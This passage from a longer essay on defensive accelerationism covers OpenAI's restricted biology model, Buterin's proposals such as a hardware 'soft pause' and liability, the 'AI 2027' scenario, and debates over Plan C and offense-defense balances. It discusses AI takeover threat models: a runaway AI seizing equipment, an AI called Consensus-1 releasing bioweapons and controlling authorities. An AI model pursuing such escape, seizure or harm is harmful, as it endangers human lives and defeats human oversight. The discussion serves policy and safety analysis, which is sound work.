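OpenAI does not mention Buterin in the launch post or the June plan. Its February post, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), uses the phrase for computer security and does not mention him either. In that post, OpenAI offered vetted defenders more capable models and set aside $10 million in credits for their work.

There is no direct evidence that OpenAI took anything from Buterin. It could have picked up the phrase from Clifford, who had spread it among people who run AI companies, or from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which had used it in 2024 without mentioning Buterin. Someone at OpenAI might also have coined it independently as an answer to e/acc. The idea behind the phrase need not have come from Buterin either, since giving defenders a new tool first is an old practice in computer security. The phrase does not seem to matter much to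 OpenAI, because it does not appear in the June plan, which was the more considered document.

Examples of governments or policy institutes using the term in their own documents are even harder to find. OpenAI's launch post includes statements from Livermore's Shankar Sundaram and Fourth Eon's Gary Abel, but both use ordinary biodefense terms such as preparedness, screening and prevention. Clifford brought the idea close to the British government but seems to have used the label only for his startup work. Policy institutes had their own names for similar aims. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* in July 2026. The report revises a plan for "winning the race against biological threats" that first appeared in 2021, well before Buterin's essay.

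### Who should hold a dangerous biology model

The Atlantic Council's report does provide part of the case for OpenAI restricting access. It states that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, and that controlled trials have shown real benefits for people with modest scientific training. Even if nearly all users of an open model are harmless, a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so the developer can't cut off a user by closing an account.

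OpenAI does not expect restricting access to work forever, because it thinks similar capabilities will keep spreading. It wants trusted partners to build strong defenses "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". The value of the restrictions therefore depends on how long they give defenders a head start and what defenders finish in that time.

Both are uncertain. OpenAI observes that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing as well as on models. This should slow attackers, who need more than good advice from a chatbot to make a weapon. But it probably slows defenders more, because a vaccine has to go through trials and then be manufactured in millions of doses. If the hackathon organizers were right about Kimi in 2025, the head start might be short compared with the time that takes.

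In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin warned that the "naive" solution to dangerous AI, creating one powerful organization and giving it all the power, would result in "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He was talking about AI that could dominate the world, a much larger danger than a company vetting biologists, but a smaller version of his objection still applies. OpenAI decides what counts as a defensive mission, chooses the applicants, monitors what they do and can cut off their access. The June plan has no outside body to which a rejected laboratory could appeal. OpenAI also relies on the American government's definition of forbidden research, so its restrictions will change whenever the government revises that definition.

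OpenAI has tried to answer a similar complaint in computer security. Its April 2026 plan for that field refers to "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted actors. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, the company rejected both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few chosen organizations, and was expanding access to thousands of verified individuals. This goes partway toward Buterin's view but, like the "democratized access" in the publicity for Buenos Aires, gives users no say in the rules. In biology, OpenAI restricts access more tightly and mostly wants institutions rather than individuals as users.

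OpenAI thus drops decentralization deliberately, whereas Clifford just said little about it. How much of the rest of d/acc OpenAI keeps is also open to dispute, since it makes some of the technology it is defending against. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having high capability in biology, with extra safeguards. The differential part of d/acc requires that protection grow faster than danger. OpenAI accepts this standard in its plan and promises to measure both. It will be measuring its own work, but it also says it will keep supporting independent evaluations.

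Buterin cannot simply tell OpenAI to release the model, because he too wants to discourage technologies that favor attackers. A closed model can also provide wide protection. If the coalition develops an Ebola vaccine with GPT-Rosalind's help, the vaccine will protect people who have no access to the model. The more practical disagreement is about the tools the program produces. Balvi makes its projects open source, while OpenAI asks only for a clear public benefit. OpenAI could require the developers it sponsors to publish their outbreak detectors and air-safety designs, where that is safe, and still restrict access to GPT-Rosalind.

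## The debate among AI safety writers and accelerationists

Buterin heard from both sides of the argument over AI before he published his first essay on d/acc. The people he thanks in *My techno-optimism* include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Sriram Krishnan, then an investor at Marc Andreessen's firm. AI safety writers mostly liked the essay. Their main complaint was that building defenses would not be enough.

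### Spending AI labor on defense

Around 2024, a writer in the effective altruism movement suggested that AI developers should do much of the defensive work themselves. Developers own what the writer calls "cognitive assets", meaning the amount and value of everything their models can produce in a given period. More chips increase the quantity, and better models increase the quality.

A developer can sell its AI models' labor to customers, which the writer thinks has mostly been good for society. It can also use the models to design better models and chips, which gives it even more labor. That loop could make AI far better than people at almost every mental task within months or years. The writer wants developers to pledge a substantial share of the labor to safety instead, including research on controlling AI, policy design, and defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics.

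This has an advantage over defense at a human pace because the faster AI improves, the more defensive work it can do. But a developer that keeps the pledge may fall behind one that doesn't. The writer suggests putting the pledge in company charters and coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. As a precedent, the writer cites OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on aligning superintelligence (getting it to do what people intend), but OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

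The writer uses Buterin's abbreviation, d/acc, but leaves the AI and the choice of projects with the companies.

### If superintelligence is a few years away

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defensive technology may take too long to deploy. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there may be no time to put air filters in every building or rewrite the world's insecure software. People would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, with regulations that upset powerful interests.

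One reader added that Buterin's examples of recovery, such as smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, were problems that people had years to fix after the damage appeared, and that people might not get a second attempt with superintelligence. Another reader replied that this depends on how much more powerful an AI becomes with more computers. If the gains shrink quickly, people who have most of the world's computers and a weaker AI they can trust could defeat a stronger AI that escaped.

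In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin asked what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He was wary of rules tied to current technology. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely source of a disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

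Buterin's first proposal was liability, which would let victims sue for harm that AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Holding users liable would encourage developers to build AI that extends a person's abilities rather than AI that acts by itself, and give them less reason to close their models or check their customers' identities. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. More unusually, he suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over on the way to causing a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

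Liability could not be enforced after human extinction because no one would be left to bring a claim. It might still reduce the risk indirectly by making the world's equipment harder for an AI to seize. Buterin himself cautions that liability does not restrain militaries and others above the law.

If Buterin were convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, which he calls a "soft pause". Manufacturers could fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only with three weekly signatures from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favored company. The scheme would not cover consumer devices. Buterin thinks a cut of this size could decide whether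 people win a fast conflict with a runaway AI.

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin had warned that any institution strong enough to enforce a pause would attract people who wanted to use it for other purposes. The all-or-nothing design is a sensible response, because a switch that stops everyone is of little use for favoring allies. But if all three bodies have to sign, any one can halt most of the world's AI by not signing, which gives each a great deal of bargaining power.

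The scheme would also be slow to take effect, because it relies on new hardware. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, locked chips would make up 90% of the stock only after about three years and four months. The critics expect human-level AI to have arrived by then. Buterin also mentions registering hardware and verifying its location, which might cover some older chips.

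Buterin describes both proposals as flawed stopgaps. He expects anything possible on a supercomputer today to be possible on a laptop in about five years, so a pause is useful only if people spend it building defenses that last.

### The reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In the bad ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. The weapons spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and they kill almost everyone.

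Buterin answered that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are now. The scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argued that a civilization that can cure aging should also be able to protect itself from disease much better than people can today.

He roughly estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a reduction that large would lower the number to one or less and stop the outbreak from growing. The combined figure assumes that the three measures don't overlap and that nearly everyone has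 them. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a weapon to spread unnoticed.

Buterin thinks a biological war against AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people do, and his calculation doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He doesn't predict an easy human victory, but he hopes that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

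The biological defenses also depend on other kinds of defense. They work only if Consensus-1 does not control the local authorities that run them, cannot hack them all at once, and does not persuade people that they are unnecessary. In the 2024 interview, Buterin said that strong defense in one domain can compensate for weak defense in another, and a listener asked how good cybersecurity could make up for weak protection against disease. The question is harder to answer after the 2025 essay, in which a failure in one domain can undo the defenses in others.

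Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings. That requires the second-strongest AI to be close behind and to be working for people. He accepts the first condition, writing that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. His argument therefore depends as much on the size of the lead as on the date. He still favors delay because he thinks superintelligence would be safer in ten years than in three, and even safer in 30. His preferred method is a treaty on the most advanced hardware that doesn't exempt militaries.

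Buterin expected superhuman AI later than 2027 and said his arguments become more compelling the longer it takes. He mentioned that some people expected longer timelines because they thought AI matches patterns but doesn't think originally. That view has held up poorly, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026) he observed that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

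### Whether AI favors attack and central control

A sympathetic reader of the 2023 essay worried that AI might inherently work against defense and decentralization. Training an AI to manipulate people is fairly straightforward because the trainer can measure whether it succeeds, but training one to protect them from manipulation seems much harder, presumably because it has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. The reader also expected AI to speed up science more than philosophy, since scientific answers are easier to check, and so to create ethical problems faster than people learn to solve them.

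In his 2025 response to "AI 2027", Buterin addressed AI persuasion by arguing that people should have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. He thinks that even if the attacker's AI is smarter, a slightly weaker one on the user's side would make the contest much fairer. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. If giving everyone such tools takes too long, he would settle for getting them to politicians, civil servants and the programmers who make the crucial decisions.

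The app is a modest precedent, because there is usually a definite answer to whether a link leads to a scam, but often not to whether a political argument is manipulative. A superhuman persuader could concentrate on arguments that are hard to classify. Buterin's position is stronger on computer security, where programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that code lacks a particular flaw. If developers have the same bug-finding AI as attackers, they can repair their software before releasing it. He concedes that he is more optimistic about this than most security experts.

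On centralization, the sympathetic reader pointed out that copies of a single AI could coordinate very easily and might profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than any company can run now. Buterin had a related worry. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than that, a small lead gets bigger.

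If a leading AI developer doubles its capabilities every year and its rival is one year behind, the leader always has twice the rival's capabilities. If the doubling time falls to a month while the rival remains a year behind, the leader will eventually have 4,096 times the rival's capabilities. Defenses that work against an opponent twice as strong may be useless against one thousands of times as strong.

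Some safety writers conclude that if somebody is going to have such a lead, it should be somebody careful. In the fall of 2026, Alexander defended a version of this view that he calls Plan C. As Buterin summarizes it, the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others, pause together just before their AI becomes truly dangerous, and spend the rest of their lead making it safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander was arguing against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that employees who think their company is building something that could end the world should quit and tell the public why. Plan C is not his first choice, since he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

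Buterin, who has admired Alexander since his teens, answers Plan C with Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from asymmetric weapons that work better for good people, such as logical argument. Buterin calls these ideas a cornerstone of his philosophy, and they closely resemble his rule that d/acc tools should work better for protecting than for destroying. Racing for a lead doesn't meet that standard, because anyone convinced of their own goodness can do it. If several companies follow Plan C, each may come to see the others as the danger. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also makes this argument.

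Buterin prefers to spread defensive AI tools widely. For the most powerful models, he suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) between countries so that no single organization holds them all. He also sympathizes with companies in China and elsewhere that publish their weights. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he doubts national schemes for sharing AI's wealth would give people in other countries any enforceable claim to it.

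Mowshowitz also rejects Alexander's argument, but on simpler grounds. He argues that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. That objection applies however widely the builders share their technology, so it includes companies that publish their weights, if their models are dangerous enough. Published weights shrink a leader's lead, but they also give attackers a model that nobody can recall. OpenAI restricts its biology model to avoid that danger. Buterin wrote in 2025 that he would not call faster progress at the frontier good just because it was open source.

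### More than one offense-defense balance

In a 2026 essay, a writer on catastrophic risk disputed the assumption, common in this debate, that there is a single offense-defense balance to shift. The writer argued that each balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and an objective, so improving one can make another worse. The writer used this argument against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mainly a matter of speeding up defensive technology, and treated Buterin's agenda as the standard form of defensive acceleration and OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense as another instance.

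The author illustrates this with three imaginary countries, here called A, B and C. If A attacks B, A has to spend 3 for every 1 that B spends on defense, a balance of 3:1. If B attacks A, B has to spend 1 for every 6 that A spends on defense, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives a compound balance of 1:2, which favors attack for both countries. B has the advantage in both cases, but A's disadvantage is smaller when A attacks, and B's advantage is larger when B attacks.

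A then builds a wall that raises the cost of B's attack until the balance is 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries now do better by defending. But C has contagious biological weapons, which it has never used on A for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Because A's wall would keep the disease in, C can now attack cheaply, and the compound balance between A and C is 1:50. The geometric mean of the two compound balances is the square root of 3 × 1/50, or about 0.245 (roughly 1:4), so A's purely defensive wall has led to a world that favors attack.

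The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. The author assumes that only fear of infection was holding C back and that the wall stops the disease, and grants that the problem might disappear if people still crossed the border in large numbers. The author also gives both conflicts equal weight, but says how to combine them is an open question.

The example leaves out the balance between A and C before the wall went up, and the result depends on it. The wall made the balance between A and B six times better, so it lowered the average only if it made the balance between A and C more than six times worse. If the balance between A and C was already below about 1:8 before the wall went up, the wall improved the average.

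How much this damages d/acc depends on who gets the defense. A vaccine that only C had would work like A's wall, because C could release a disease without fear of catching it, but a vaccine that everyone had would protect A too. Buterin's preference for open-source defenses avoids some of this problem, while a country that keeps its defenses to itself may create it. He had also warned in the 2024 interview that military technology easily has unintended consequences, even when its makers have a particular war in mind at first and know which side they favor.

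The author does not want to abandon defensive technology, which is easier to justify against a lone terrorist because everyone knows who the attacker is. Against rival states, the author puts more faith in alliances, investigation and diplomacy, but still considers careful work on defense important. Buterin doesn't rely on technology alone either, and by 2025 he was recommending a hardware treaty and more transparency at AI companies.

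### Verdon's case for e/acc

Guillaume Verdon, who helped found e/acc under the name Beff Jezos and runs the computing company Extropic, debated Buterin in March 2026. The crypto arm of a16z, Andreessen's investment firm, hosted the debate. Even there, it had become normal to treat d/acc as the rival to e/acc. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes d/acc as accelerating more carefully, so that power doesn't become concentrated and people don't lose control.

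E/acc's founders argue from physics that life and civilization grow by finding and using energy, and that markets guide this growth better than planners could. The debate covered thermodynamics, entropy and civilization for about 20 minutes before reaching the core disagreement. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), which reposted the discussion in April, describes the dispute as being about whether AI progress can or should be steered.

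The evidence on whether technological development can be steered is mixed. Governments have put the ozone layer on course to recover and made solar power cheap sooner than the market would have. AI may be harder to steer because the rewards for ignoring an agreement are so large, and Buterin himself says that whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. Thermodynamics cannot settle whether technological development should be steered. Even if civilizations tend to use more and more energy, they could do so in many different futures, including some in which people no longer make the decisions.

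Buterin's main written response to e/acc rests on this last possibility. In *d/acc: one year later*, he objects that even a decentralized e/acc has no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole will lose power to AI.

Buterin and Verdon spent about 18 minutes of the debate on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, compared with about eight on whether to slow AI down. Buterin's point on growth rates gives accelerationists who don't want a few people or companies to control AI a particular reason to worry. If progress becomes faster than exponential, going as fast as possible may give one company an unbeatable lead.
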